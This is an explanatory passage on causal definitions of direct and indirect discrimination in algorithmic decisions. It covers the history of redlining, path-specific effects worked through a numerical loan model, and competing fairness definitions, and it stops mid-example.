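# Causal definitions of direct and indirect discrimination: path-specific effects and redlining attributes in algorithmic decisions

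## Direct and indirect discrimination, redlining, and causal graphs

Causal definitions of discrimination classify the influence of a characteristic such as race or sex on a decision by the route it takes. A bank may turn down an applicant because she is Black. It may instead turn her down because of her address, which in a segregated city depends heavily on her race, or because of her income, which may also differ between racial groups for reasons outside the bank's control. Lenders, employers and insurers now rely on predictive models built from records of past decisions, and these models can reproduce past unequal treatment without anyone intending it. This risk has led to interest in distinguishing the routes. Characteristics on which law or morality restricts differential treatment are called protected attributes. In US lending, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids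 creditors to discriminate on grounds including race, sex, religion and age.

Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment of a person because of the protected attribute itself. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, give the example of a university that rejects a qualified applicant just because she is a woman. An admissions officer who feels no hostility towards women, but thinks they are more likely to drop out and rejects her for that reason, still discriminates directly.

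Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule applies to everybody and does not mention the protected attribute, but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. For example, a fire service that makes recruits carry a heavy load up a ladder will probably turn away more women than men. The test is not discriminatory if firefighters have to do this in their work, but it would be if it were used for a desk job. The standard example in the computer science literature is a lender who decides by zip code, the US postal code, which is neutral on its face but correlates with race because people of different races tend to live in different areas.

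### Redlining

The zip-code example comes from American mortgage lending. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* defines redlining as denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify for a loan. The beliefs behind the practice predate any federal programme. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023), in *The HOLC Maps*, cite the 1924 code of ethics of the National Association of Real Estate Boards, which prohibited members from bringing into a neighbourhood people of any race or nationality whose presence would lower property values.

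During the Depression, two new federal agencies took up the same ideas. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), founded in 1933, bought and refinanced about a million mortgages on which borrowers had fallen behind. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded a year later, insured new mortgages from private lenders, and by 1949 it insured the mortgages on about a third of newly built homes.

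Between 1935 and 1940 HOLC staff, working with local brokers and lenders, divided more than 200 cities into neighbourhoods and graded the risk of lending in each as A (green), B (blue), C (yellow) or D (red). They considered the age, condition and price of the housing, as well as who lived there. Their standard form had an entry for the "infiltration" of Black and foreign-born people. Nelson, in *Mapping Inequality*, quotes a description of a New Haven neighbourhood that would have earned a higher rating had it not been "entirely Jewish". Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, found a form from Tacoma, Washington, on which the surveyor thought the area might pass as "low yellow" if not for its Black and immigrant families. The FHA drew its own maps and later destroyed almost all of them. Its 1938 Underwriting Manual warned of the "infiltration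 of inharmonious racial groups" and recommended covenants in property deeds to keep them out.

According to Mallach (2024), in *Rethinking Redlining*, community activists in Chicago coined the word "redlining" in the late 1960s; Metropolitics' *Before Redlining and Beyond* credits John McKnight of the US Commission on Civil Rights. People linked the word to the red ink on the HOLC's maps only after the historian Kenneth Jackson came across the maps in the National Archives in the late 1970s. People now use the word for almost any denial of loans or services to an area because of its residents' race or ethnicity.

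The Federal Reserve Board, which enforces fair-lending law against banks, defines redlining as "a form of illegal disparate treatment", the US category that roughly matches *direct* discrimination. Zhang and colleagues use the same word for *indirect* discrimination. The two usages fit different lenders, though the lenders' loan records could look much alike. The Board's definition fits a lender that avoids a district because Black people live there, while Zhang and colleagues' usage fits one that uses zip codes because they seem to predict default, without considering race.

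### What historians dispute

The debate is about how much effect the HOLC maps themselves had. Both sides accept that redlining happened and that federal agencies practised it. Markley (2024), in *Federal ‘redlining’ maps*, calls the two camps "HOLC Culpablism" and "HOLC Scepticism".

Aaronson and colleagues compared city blocks on either side of HOLC boundaries, using as controls other boundaries where neighbourhoods had differed in similar ways before the maps but the HOLC drew no line. They attribute to the maps 15 to 30 percent of the gaps between D and C neighbourhoods in homeownership and in the Black share of the population from 1950 to 1980, and 40 percent of the gap in house values. Sceptics respond that the lending patterns were set before the maps existed. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, traced more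 than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro through county land records. They found that the HOLC had made 90 percent of its loans before its mapping began, and had lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers. The FHA, by contrast, had from the beginning shut out the neighbourhoods where most Black residents lived, and it continued to do so in the same way after the maps appeared. In Greensboro, which had about 1,300 Black homeowners by 1940, the researchers found only one FHA-insured loan to a Black borrower.

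This is strong evidence that the maps did not guide the FHA. But the land records trace federal activity, not house prices or private lending, so the maps may still have affected those. The HOLC mapped only cities of more than 40,000 people. In *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024) trained an algorithm to draw the maps that smaller cities would have received, then compared neighbourhoods with the same real or predicted grade. Property values in the red areas of mapped cities fell and stayed depressed until the early 1980s, though the effect is no longer detectable.

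If both sets of findings hold, the maps must have had their effect largely through someone other than the FHA, most plausibly private lenders, but there is little documentary evidence on this. Amy Hillier, whose archival research did much to start the sceptical case, says in Penn LDI's *One Agency’s Maps Are Known for Documenting Redlining* that the HOLC did not share the maps widely with the private sector. Reaves, Newton and colleagues (2026), in *How the Federal Home Loan Bank Board Shared Home Owners' Loan Corporation Maps*, argue that the HOLC's parent agency did pass them to private lenders.

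A separate dispute, over how the neighbourhoods got their grades, involves a problem similar to the one that causal definitions of discrimination address. In nine of the ten largest US cities, over 95 percent of Black homeowners lived in D zones. Fishback and colleagues asked whether the map-makers gave these neighbourhoods the lowest grade because Black families lived there, or because discrimination in jobs, schooling and housing had already confined those families to districts with crowded, dilapidated and depreciating houses. They estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 percent of this concentration. Most Black families lived deep inside areas that met the criteria for a D anyway, far from any boundary that bias might have shifted. The researchers still call the map-makers' views racist, but their estimate separates race as a reason for the grade from race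 as a cause of the conditions that led to it.

### Why deleting race is not enough

An algorithm can still discriminate when the protected attribute is withheld from it, as the 1930s maps show. Almost all Black residents of the mapped cities lived in red zones, compared with about half of the white residents of major cities. A lender who knew nothing about applicants' race but refused every loan in a red zone would therefore refuse nearly every Black applicant and about half of the white ones. Most people in the red zones were white, but the disparity depends on the share of each group that the rule excludes.

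A predictive model can reproduce redlining without a map. If past loan officers turned down Black applicants, the refusals in their records follow race, and a model trained without the race column can still learn much of that pattern from zip codes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that dropping the protected attribute removes direct discrimination but not indirect discrimination, and often makes the model considerably less accurate.

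Also removing every attribute correlated with race would create a different problem. Income is correlated with race in the United States, and a lender who cannot consider income loses one of the best predictors of repayment. The lender may therefore have to allow some causal paths from race to the decision and block others, which requires a way to represent those paths, such as a causal graph.

### The loan model

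A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops, so that nobody who follows the arrows can return to the starting point. Zhang and colleagues use a small one for a bank's loan decisions. It has four variables (race, zip code, income and the loan decision) and five arrows. Race points to zip code, to income and to the decision; zip code and income each point to the decision. A path is a chain of arrows leading from the protected attribute to the decision, and this graph has three:

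- race → loan, the direct path;
- race → zip code → loan;
- race → income → loan.

Zip code and income are mediators, meaning variables that lie on a path from the protected attribute to the decision. Deleting race from the bank's inputs removes the arrow from race to loan but leaves the other four arrows in place.

The arrow from race to income represents the fact that some groups in a society earn less, and someone can draw it without thinking this is fair. Zhang and colleagues treat the zip-code path as unjustified and the income path as explainable, since it is reasonable to refuse a loan to someone who earns too little to repay it. These judgements are added to the graph and do not change its arrows. Missing arrows are also assumptions. The graph has no arrow between income and zip code, although in real cities people with more money can live in different places. Adding an arrow from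 income to zip code would create a fourth path, from race through income and then zip code to the loan.

Each variable also comes with a table of probabilities, one for every combination of values of its direct causes. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete profile (the bar reads "given"):

P(race, zip, income, loan) = P(race) × P(zip | race) × P(income | race) × P(loan | race, zip, income)

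With the tables in hand an analyst can work out the result of an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside instead of waiting to see what value it takes. The notation is do(race = *r*). The analyst strikes out the table for race, writes *r* wherever race appears in the other tables, and adds up over all zip codes and incomes:

P(loan | do(race = *r*)) = Σ P(zip | *r*) × P(income | *r*) × P(loan | *r*, zip, income)

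Setting a variable to a value generally differs from observing that value. Suppose an analyst compares approval rates in two zip codes whose residents differ in race. Because race also affects income, the residents differ in income too, so the comparison reflects more than the effect of the address. Setting every applicant's zip code to the same value would leave their race and income unchanged.

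For race itself the distinction disappears in this model, because no arrow points into race. Zhang and colleagues assume as much for protected attributes in general, on the ground that they are inherent in a person. Under that assumption the raw difference in approval rates between two racial groups equals the total effect of race: the change in the decision when race changes and every path carries the change. (Where the assumption fails, some of the raw difference may not be an effect of race at all.)

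The raw difference in approval rates is a poor measure of discrimination. Three banks could each approve 70 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants for different reasons. At the first, loan officers act on the race given on the application form. The second refuses certain zip codes, and the third looks only at income. A regulator who saw only the 20-point gap could not tell them apart. A gap of zero is no more informative, since a bank might slightly favour Black applicants on the direct path and offset that through its zip-code rule. Zhang and colleagues object to the older statistical measures of discrimination because those measures count the whole difference as discrimination, including the part that income explains.

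Separating the paths depends on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. The Tacoma surveyor made one when he wrote that his area might have been yellow with different residents. The loan model requires stranger ones, which give race two values at once. For the direct path, Zhang and colleagues imagine that the bank is told to treat Black applicants as white, while the applicants' zip codes and incomes stay the same. For the zip-code path, the bank still treats the applicants as Black and their incomes stay the same, but their zip codes become what they would have been had the applicants been white. Intervening on race alone cannot produce either situation, because changing race affects the decision through all three paths at once.

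## Path-specific effects: measuring what one route carries

Race appears three times in the loan model's formula for approvals, once for each arrow that leaves it. Changing race in all three places gives the total effect. A path-specific effect is the change in the decision when race changes in only some of those places, so that the change in race affects the decision only through the chosen paths.

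### Nested counterfactuals

To measure the zip-code path, an analyst needs to know where a Black applicant would have lived had she been white. The analyst can't observe that address, so he has to infer it under the hypothesis that the applicant is white, then use it under the hypothesis that she is Black and lives there.

This is a nested counterfactual, which *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) describes as the response to setting a variable to the value it would have had under a different intervention. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019) point out in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* that the do notation cannot express this.

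Let C be 0 for the disadvantaged group (here, Black applicants) and 1 for the advantaged group (white applicants). Z is 1 if the bank has not flagged the applicant's zip code as risky, I is 1 if her income is high, and Y is 1 if the bank approves the loan. Z(1) is the value Z would have if C were 1. Y(0, Z(1), I(0)) is the decision she would get if the bank treated her as Black, but she had the zip code she would have had as a white person and the income she would have had as a Black person. E[ ] is the average over applicants, so E[Y] is the approval rate.

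For a change from C = 0 to C = 1, every effect has the same baseline, E[Y(0, Z(0), I(0))], and the definitions differ only in what they compare with it:

- total effect: E[Y(1, Z(1), I(1))] − baseline;
- natural direct effect: E[Y(1, Z(0), I(0))] − baseline;
- natural indirect effect: E[Y(0, Z(1), I(1))] − baseline;
- effect through zip code only: E[Y(0, Z(1), I(0))] − baseline;
- effect through income only: E[Y(0, Z(0), I(1))] − baseline.

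### Where the definitions come from

The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the direct effect this way in 1992 and called it the "pure" direct effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates their idea with smokers who quit, where the direct effect is the part of the resulting change in heart attacks that does not come through high blood pressure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl renamed the effect "natural", and according to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) he did so to emphasise that the mediator keeps its natural variation from person to person.

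The alternative is a *controlled* direct effect, where the analyst holds the mediator at one chosen value for everybody. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on him, because without it he would take no aspirin. It does have a controlled direct effect if his doctor makes him take aspirin whether or not he is on the drug. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because isolating one would require blocking the direct path. An analyst can block a path through zip code by holding zip code fixed, but the direct arrow from race to the decision has no variable along it that could be held fixed.

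Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, recalls that researchers abandoned natural effects for nine years because no experiment can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. His 2001 paper gave conditions for estimating these effects from data and linked them to discrimination. It quotes a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court that the question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the ...". Pearl reads this as a natural direct effect. In his hiring example, the direct effect of a change from male to female is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if men had women's qualifications. A government choosing between gender-blind hiring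 and education reform would want to know both.

The same paper contains the general definition. The analyst selects some of the arrows in the graph. Each variable then receives new values along the selected arrows and, along all the others, the values it would have received without the change. The path-specific effect is the total effect in this altered model.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) applies the definition to AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. The question is how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The drug can still give them pneumonia, but the arrow from antibiotics to survival works as if they had not taken AZT. Neither the direct nor the indirect effect measures this, so the analyst has to be able to switch individual arrows.

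The loan model needs this general version if income affects where people live, which adds the path race → income → zip code → loan. The effect along that path compares the baseline with Y(0, Z(0, I(1)), I(0)). Here the applicant's address reflects the income she would have had as a white person, but the bank's form shows the income she would have had as a Black person. An analyst may be unable to determine the size of such an effect from data, even after measuring every variable. If income does not affect where people live, the calculation is simpler and fits on one page.

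### The loan model in numbers

Suppose that 30 percent of Black applicants and 80 percent of white applicants live in unflagged zip codes, and that 40 percent and 60 percent respectively have high incomes. Within each group, zip code and income are independent. The bank approves an application with probability

0.10 + 0.30Z + 0.40I + 0.05C + 0.10CZ

An unflagged zip code adds 30 percentage points to an applicant's chances, a high income adds 40, and being white adds 5. The last term adds another 10 points for applicants who are white *and* live in an unflagged zip code. This term is called an interaction because the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. At this bank, an unflagged zip code raises a white applicant's chances by 40 points and a Black applicant's by 30.

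To get a group's approval rate, the analyst replaces Z and I with the group's shares:

- C = 0: 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.35
- C = 1: 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.71

The total effect is therefore 0.71 − 0.35 = 0.36.

For the direct effect, the bank treats applicants as white, but their zip codes and incomes remain those of the Black group. Their approval rate is 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.43, 0.08 above the baseline.

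For the zip-code effect, the bank treats applicants as Black and they have the Black group's incomes, but 80 percent of them live in unflagged zip codes. The rate is 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.50, so the effect is 0.15.

For the income effect, we change only the incomes, setting them to those of the white group. The rate is then 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.43, and the effect is 0.08.

These three effects add up to 0.31, but the total effect is 0.36, and the graph has no other path. The missing 0.05 comes from the interaction. An applicant gets the extra 10 points only if the bank treats her as white and her zip code is unflagged. When only the bank's treatment changes, 30 percent of applicants qualify, which adds 0.03. When only the zip codes change, nobody qualifies, because the bank still treats everyone as Black. When both change, 80 percent qualify, which adds 0.08. The direct effect already includes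 0.03 of this, but the other 0.05 appears only when both paths carry the change, so none of the separate effects includes it.

Zhang and colleagues note that the direct and indirect effects they measure may not add up to the effect of both sets of paths combined. In this bank, the effects are 0.08 through the direct path alone and 0.15 through the zip-code path alone, which sum to 0.23. When both paths carry the change, the approval rate rises by 0.28, from 0.35 to 0.63.

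### Changing race in the other direction

An analyst could equally start with white applicants and ask what would happen if they were Black. The baseline approval rate is then 0.71. If the bank treats them as Black but they keep their zip codes and incomes, it approves 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.58 of them, so the direct effect is −0.13. Giving them only the Black group's zip codes lowers the rate from 0.71 to 0.51, and giving them only its incomes lowers it to 0.63.

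| Path that carries the change | From C = 0 to C = 1 | From C = 1 to C = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| Through zip code | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| Through income | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Sum of the three | 0.31 | −0.41 |
| Total effect | 0.36 | −0.36 |

The total effect changes only in sign. The income effect does too, because income does not interact with anything. The other two effects change in both sign and size, and the sum that was too small in one direction is too large in the other.

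The natural direct effect depends on which group we start from because the two groups live in different places. The bank's preference for white applicants is 5 points in a flagged zip code and 15 points in an unflagged one. These are the controlled direct effects, and Pearl shows that in simple graphs like this one, the natural direct effect is their weighted average. The weights are the shares of people in each kind of zip code before the change. With the Black group's addresses, the average is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.08. With the white group's addresses, it is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.13.

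Suppose a regulator orders the bank to stop acting on race. Either of two policies would close the direct path, but they leave different gaps. If the bank treats everybody as it now treats white applicants, the Black approval rate rises from 35 to 43 percent and a gap of 28 points remains. If it treats everybody as it now treats Black applicants, the white approval rate falls from 71 to 58 percent and the gap is 23 points.

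### Does each path have a contribution?

The direct path's share of the total effect depends on the direction of the change. The bank's direct effect of 0.08 is 22 percent of the total of 0.36, but when the change is reversed, the direct path accounts for 36 percent, even though the bank and its applicants are the same. It is still natural to read a direct effect as a share of the total. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* refers to the "fraction" of an effect that goes through a pathway, and Shingaki and Kuroki (2024), in *New Proportion Measures of Discrimination Based on Natural Direct and Indirect Effects*, seek a measure of the proportion of discrimination that is direct.

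The philosopher Naftali Weinberger thinks the reading is mistaken. His argument in *Path-Specific Effects* (2019) starts from a puzzle that Germund Hesslow published in 1976. Birth-control pills can cause thrombosis through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. Most people would say that the pill has opposite effects by two routes. The philosopher Ellery Eells denied that it has both effects in any population. The pill might have a different overall effect among women for whom it did not prevent pregnancy, but in his view we could learn nothing from that about women for whom it does.

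Weinberger concedes part of this. If the pill and pregnancy interact, the pill has no single direct effect that holds whether or not the woman is pregnant. But one can still ask what a *particular* change, from not taking the pill to taking it, would do if it acted only through the direct path. Pregnancy is then held at the value it would have had without the pill. For a woman who does take the pill and wonders what would have happened otherwise, the starting point is different, so the answer may differ too. Weinberger calls the two versions the "sufficient" and the "necessary" direct effect. For the bank, the sufficient effect is 0.08 and the necessary effect is 0.13.

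On this view, a path-specific effect measures what one path would transmit if the others did not transmit the change, so these effects need not sum to the total effect. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all white applicants live in unflagged zip codes and all Black applicants in flagged ones, and that a bank approves anyone who is white *or* has an unflagged zip code. Changing either attribute is enough to get a Black applicant approved, so the direct effect of race and the effect through zip code both equal 1. The total effect is also 1, so adding the two would count the same approval twice. If the bank instead requires applicants to be white *and* have an unflagged zip code, changing only one attribute achieves nothing, so both effects are 0 while the total effect is still 1. Treating the effects as shares of the total would then attribute none of the disparity to either path.

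Weinberger (2022) argues in *Path-Specific Discrimination* that a change from Black to white and a change from white to Black correspond to distinct effects, so a path's "contribution" is ambiguous until someone specifies the change. In the loan model, the two effects differ by 5 points, which is the product of the interaction (0.10) and the difference between the groups' shares in unflagged zip codes (0.5). If either factor were close to zero, an analyst could safely ignore the ambiguity. Computing the effects in both directions is an easy way to check.

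### Why linear models hide the problem

For most of the twentieth century, social scientists studied causal paths with linear models, where these complications do not arise. In Pearl's version, each unit of a treatment T raises a mediator M by α and directly raises the outcome by β, and each unit of M raises the outcome by γ. The direct effect is β, the indirect effect is the product αγ, and the total effect is β + αγ. Changing T from 1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1 reverses the signs of these effects but does not change their sizes. Pearl attributes this to "effect constancy," meaning that the effect of one variable does not depend on the level of another.

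Without the interaction term in the bank example, the direct effect would be 0.05, the zip-code effect 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, and the income effect 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08. These add up to the new total effect, 0.28, and each is the same size in both directions.

A linear model can mislead an analyst when race and zip code interact in a bank's decisions. Suppose there are equally many Black and white applicants, and the analyst runs an ordinary least-squares regression of approvals on race, zip code and income, with no interaction term. With enough data, the estimates would be about 0.108 for the direct path, 0.172 for the path through zip code and 0.080 for the path through income. They add up to exactly 0.36, the correct total, so the sum doesn't reveal the problem. But the regression has divided the interaction between its race and zip code terms, so 0.108 is not the direct effect of changing race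 in either direction.

### Getting the effects to add up

Even with an interaction, the total effect can be written as a sum. Pearl proves that it always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. For the bank, the reverse indirect effect is the change in white applicants' approval rate when they get the Black group's zip codes and incomes but the bank still treats them as white. The rate falls from 0.71 to 0.43, an effect of −0.28, so the total effect is 0.08 + 0.28 = 0.36. The total effect also equals the indirect effect minus the reverse direct effect. The indirect effect is 0.58 − 0.35 = 0.23 and the reverse direct effect is −0.13, which again gives 0.23 + 0.13 = 0.36.

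Some textbooks build one of these sums into their definitions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the indirect effect with the treatment on, so that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, and notes that it could also be defined with the treatment off. For the bank, the first convention gives an indirect effect of 0.28 and the second gives 0.23. When a study reports that its effects "sum to the total", readers need to know which convention it used.

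The same method works for any set of paths. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) shows that the effect along chosen paths and the effect along the rest add up to the total, provided that the analyst measures the rest with the chosen paths already carrying the change. In practice one can switch on the bank's paths one at a time and record how much each step adds:

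- direct, then zip code, then income: 0.08 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.36;
- zip code, then direct, then income: 0.15 + 0.13 + 0.08 = 0.36.

The extra 0.05 is assigned to whichever of the two interacting paths comes later. There are six possible orders, and the position of income makes no difference. Since the causal graph gives no reason to prefer one order, an obvious compromise is to average over all six. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the proceeds of joint work among contributors in the same way. The direct path is then assigned (0.08 + 0.13) / 2 = 0.105, the zip-code path (0.15 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.175, and income still 0.08. These add up to 0.36, and reversing the change reverses their signs but not their sizes.

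But the averages no longer measure what the definitions were meant to measure. A direct effect of 0.105 would be right for a group in which 55 percent of people lived in unflagged zip codes, but that is not the share among either the Black or the white applicants. The averaging also splits the 0.05 equally between race and zip code, a convention that the bank's records could not show to be wrong. An analyst who would rather not divide the 0.05 can list it separately, as an effect of the two paths together.

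Researchers still try to divide total effects into parts that add up. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) aims to split a total effect into four components, one for each path in its graph. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) divides the accuracy that a predictive model loses under fairness constraints into losses for individual paths. *Causal Mediation*, a 2025 preprint, argues against making decomposition the goal, since outside linear models there is no unique way to divide the total. It recommends settling the research question first and then choosing the effect that answers it. In the bank example, the 0.08 measures how many more Black applicants the bank would have approved had it treated them as white, while the 0.13 measures how much white applicants gained from not being treated as Black. The 0.105 doesn't answer either question.

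## Causal definitions of direct and indirect discrimination

Using a path-specific effect to measure discrimination requires deciding which paths to include and how large an effect must be to count as discrimination. Zhang and colleagues begin with a list of redlining attributes, which are mediators whose use in the decision has no objective justification. Direct discrimination is the effect along the arrow from race to the loan. Indirect discrimination is the combined effect along all paths that contain at least one redlining attribute. Any remaining effect, such as the effect through income alone, is explainable and counts as neither.

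They claim discrimination when an effect exceeds a threshold τ, which the user sets according to the law. Their own figure is 0.05, or five percentage points, which they attribute to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. To cover discrimination against either group, they test the change in both directions:

D(0 → 1) > τ or D(1 → 0) > τ

Here D is the direct effect in the test for direct discrimination and the effect through the redlining attributes in the test for indirect discrimination.

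With τ at 0.05, the bank in the loan model discriminates against Black applicants directly and indirectly, since they would gain 8 points on the direct path and 15 through zip code. White applicants would lose from the reverse changes, so the bank does not discriminate against them. The rule counts only gains, which can affect the result when race and zip code interact. With τ at 0.10, the bank would pass the test for direct discrimination because Black applicants would gain only 8 points, even though white applicants would lose 13 if the bank treated them as Black.

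Other definitions differ from this one in which causal paths count as discrimination, whether they compare groups or individuals, whether the hypothetical change is to race or to its proxy, and how they handle common causes.

### Which paths count

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two opposite presumptions about the paths from race to a decision. A sceptic regards every path as suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, which is a variable that race affects in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. The decision exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if any path reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. Someone with the "benevolent" view accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, which is any variable affected by race that we choose to label as one. A path through a proxy amounts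 to *potential proxy discrimination*.

If income is a resolving variable, the bank's use of race and its use of zip code both count as unresolved discrimination. If zip code is the only proxy, the zip-code path counts as potential proxy discrimination, but the direct path does not because it contains no proxy. However, a bank never observes race itself, only a ticked box, a name or a face, and if we label the ticked box a proxy, the direct path counts too.

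The presumption matters most for variables that nobody has classified. Suppose the bank starts using applicants' shopping records, which differ by race for reasons no one has studied. The sceptic treats this as discrimination until someone justifies it. Zhang and colleagues would count it as discrimination only after someone had listed shopping records as a redlining attribute.

People who agree on which variables are justified can still disagree about a path. If income affects where people live, the path race → income → zip code → loan contains a justified mediator, income, and an unjustified one, zip code. Zhang and colleagues count this path as indirect discrimination because it passes through zip code. Under the sceptical definition, it is acceptable because it passes through income. The first answer makes sense if the bank should not use addresses at all, and the second if the only objection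 to addresses is that they carry influence of race that is not justified by income.

Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, avoid the problem by classifying paths instead of variables. They define discrimination as an effect along paths that someone has disallowed, and which paths those are depends on the domain. Kilbertus and colleagues agree that a full treatment would judge every path separately, but they consider this tedious in practice. Nabi and Shpitser also replace the threshold with a lower and an upper limit on the effect, usually chosen so that the effect is zero. If we disallow both the direct path and the zip-code path, the bank has a single discriminatory effect of 0.28. Like the raw gap, a single figure for several paths can be zero because opposite effects cancel.

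Under the strictest definition, counterfactual fairness (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, *Counterfactual Fairness*, 2017), a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. Every causal path from group membership to the decision counts, including the one through income. Suppose a bank could foresee exactly who would repay and lent only to those people. If prejudiced employers had denied some Black applicants the jobs that would have let them repay, race would be a cause of default, and the bank's decisions would still be unfair under this definition.

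Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. In the loan model, race affects both zip code and income, so the bank would have to estimate background factors, such as thrift, that affect income but do not depend on race.

Estimating a factor such as a driver's aggressiveness can require information about race. In one example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that doesn't know drivers' race and sets prices by car colour alone will unfairly overcharge this group. If the insurer also knows each driver's race, it can subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race and, in a linear model, charge for aggressiveness alone.

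All these verdicts depend on the graph as well as the data. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two graphs that generate the same data on the protected attribute, the features, the true outcome and the best possible prediction. In both graphs, the protected attribute influences the prediction through a resolving variable, but in one of them it also does so along paths that avoid that variable. An auditor with unlimited data but no graph therefore could not tell whether the prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination.

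### Equal qualifications

Economists make a similar choice when they decide who counts as equally qualified. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) defines total discrimination as the disparity between equally qualified members of different groups. The direct part comes from treating people differently because of their group when their other observable characteristics are the same. The rest is systemic discrimination, which arises because decisions made elsewhere or at other times have affected those characteristics.

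In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US Supreme Court case, a company required a high school diploma for internal transfers. The company applied the rule to everyone, so there was no direct discrimination. But Black employees who could do the work were less likely to have a diploma, partly because of discrimination in schooling. Comparing Black and white employees with the same education would not have revealed this indirect discrimination.

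The result therefore depends on what "equally qualified" means, and Bohren and colleagues want researchers to state their choice. For the bank, we could take income as the qualification and compare Black and white applicants who earn the same. The gap is 28 points, made up of 13 points of direct discrimination, measured at the white group's addresses, and 15 points of systemic discrimination through zip code. Alternatively, we could compare people who had the same abilities when they started work. If the groups did not differ in ability at that point, the gap is the full 36 points, and systemic discrimination rises to 23 because it now includes the income path. Choosing income as the qualification has the same result as declaring it a resolving variable.

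Bohren and colleagues also measured the two parts in an experiment with hiring managers, who rated three sets of résumés:

- Set A had distinctively white names.
- Set B had distinctively Black names and the same distribution of work experience as set A.
- Set C had distinctively Black names and less work experience, reflecting the rate at which Black applicants had got through entry-level hiring in an earlier study.

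Set B represents a nested counterfactual, an applicant whom managers see as Black but who has the work history she would have had if earlier employers had treated her as white. The difference between A and B measures direct discrimination, which was small and statistically insignificant. The difference between A and C was about 20 percent of a standard deviation, so nearly all of it was systemic. Direct discrimination can be a much larger share of the total elsewhere. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) applies the same split to earnings and estimates total discrimination against Black workers at $3,740 a year, of which $2,230 is direct.

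### Groups and individuals

*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) classifies the measures of Zhang and colleagues and of Kilbertus and colleagues as group-level, and counterfactual fairness as individual-level. A group average can hide discrimination. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) imagine a start-up that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. If equal numbers of young and older people apply, these differences cancel out and the natural direct effect of sex is zero, although the company uses sex in every decision. A non-zero direct effect therefore proves direct discrimination, but direct discrimination can also occur when the effect is zero.

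Plečko and Bareinboim respond by averaging over narrower groups, the narrowest possible being a single person. In their example the women tend to be younger than the men, so among women alone the two effects no longer cancel.

Counterfactual fairness conditions on everything the records contain about an applicant. For a Black applicant, it requires that

P(Y(0) = 1 | zip code, income, C = 0) = P(Y(1) = 1 | zip code, income, C = 0)

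Y(0) is the decision she gets as a Black applicant, and Y(1) is the decision she would get if she were white and the change affected the decision through every path. Kusner and colleagues compute the right-hand side in three steps. They infer her probable background factors from her records, change her race in the model, and work out her new zip code, income and decision with those background factors held fixed.

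Take a Black applicant with a low income and a flagged zip code, whose chance of approval is 10 percent. To find her chance as a white applicant, we need to know where *she* would have lived and what *she* would have earned, and the group shares do not tell us. Two assumptions fit them equally well:

- Everyone has a fixed rank within their group for address and for income, the two ranks are unrelated, and people would keep them if their race changed. The applicant is in the bottom 70 percent for address, while only the bottom 20 percent of white applicants live in flagged zip codes, so her chance of an unflagged one is 5 in 7. Similar reasoning gives her a 1 in 3 chance of a high income. Her chance of approval would be 0.15 + 0.40 × 5/7 + 0.40 × 1/3, or about 57 percent.
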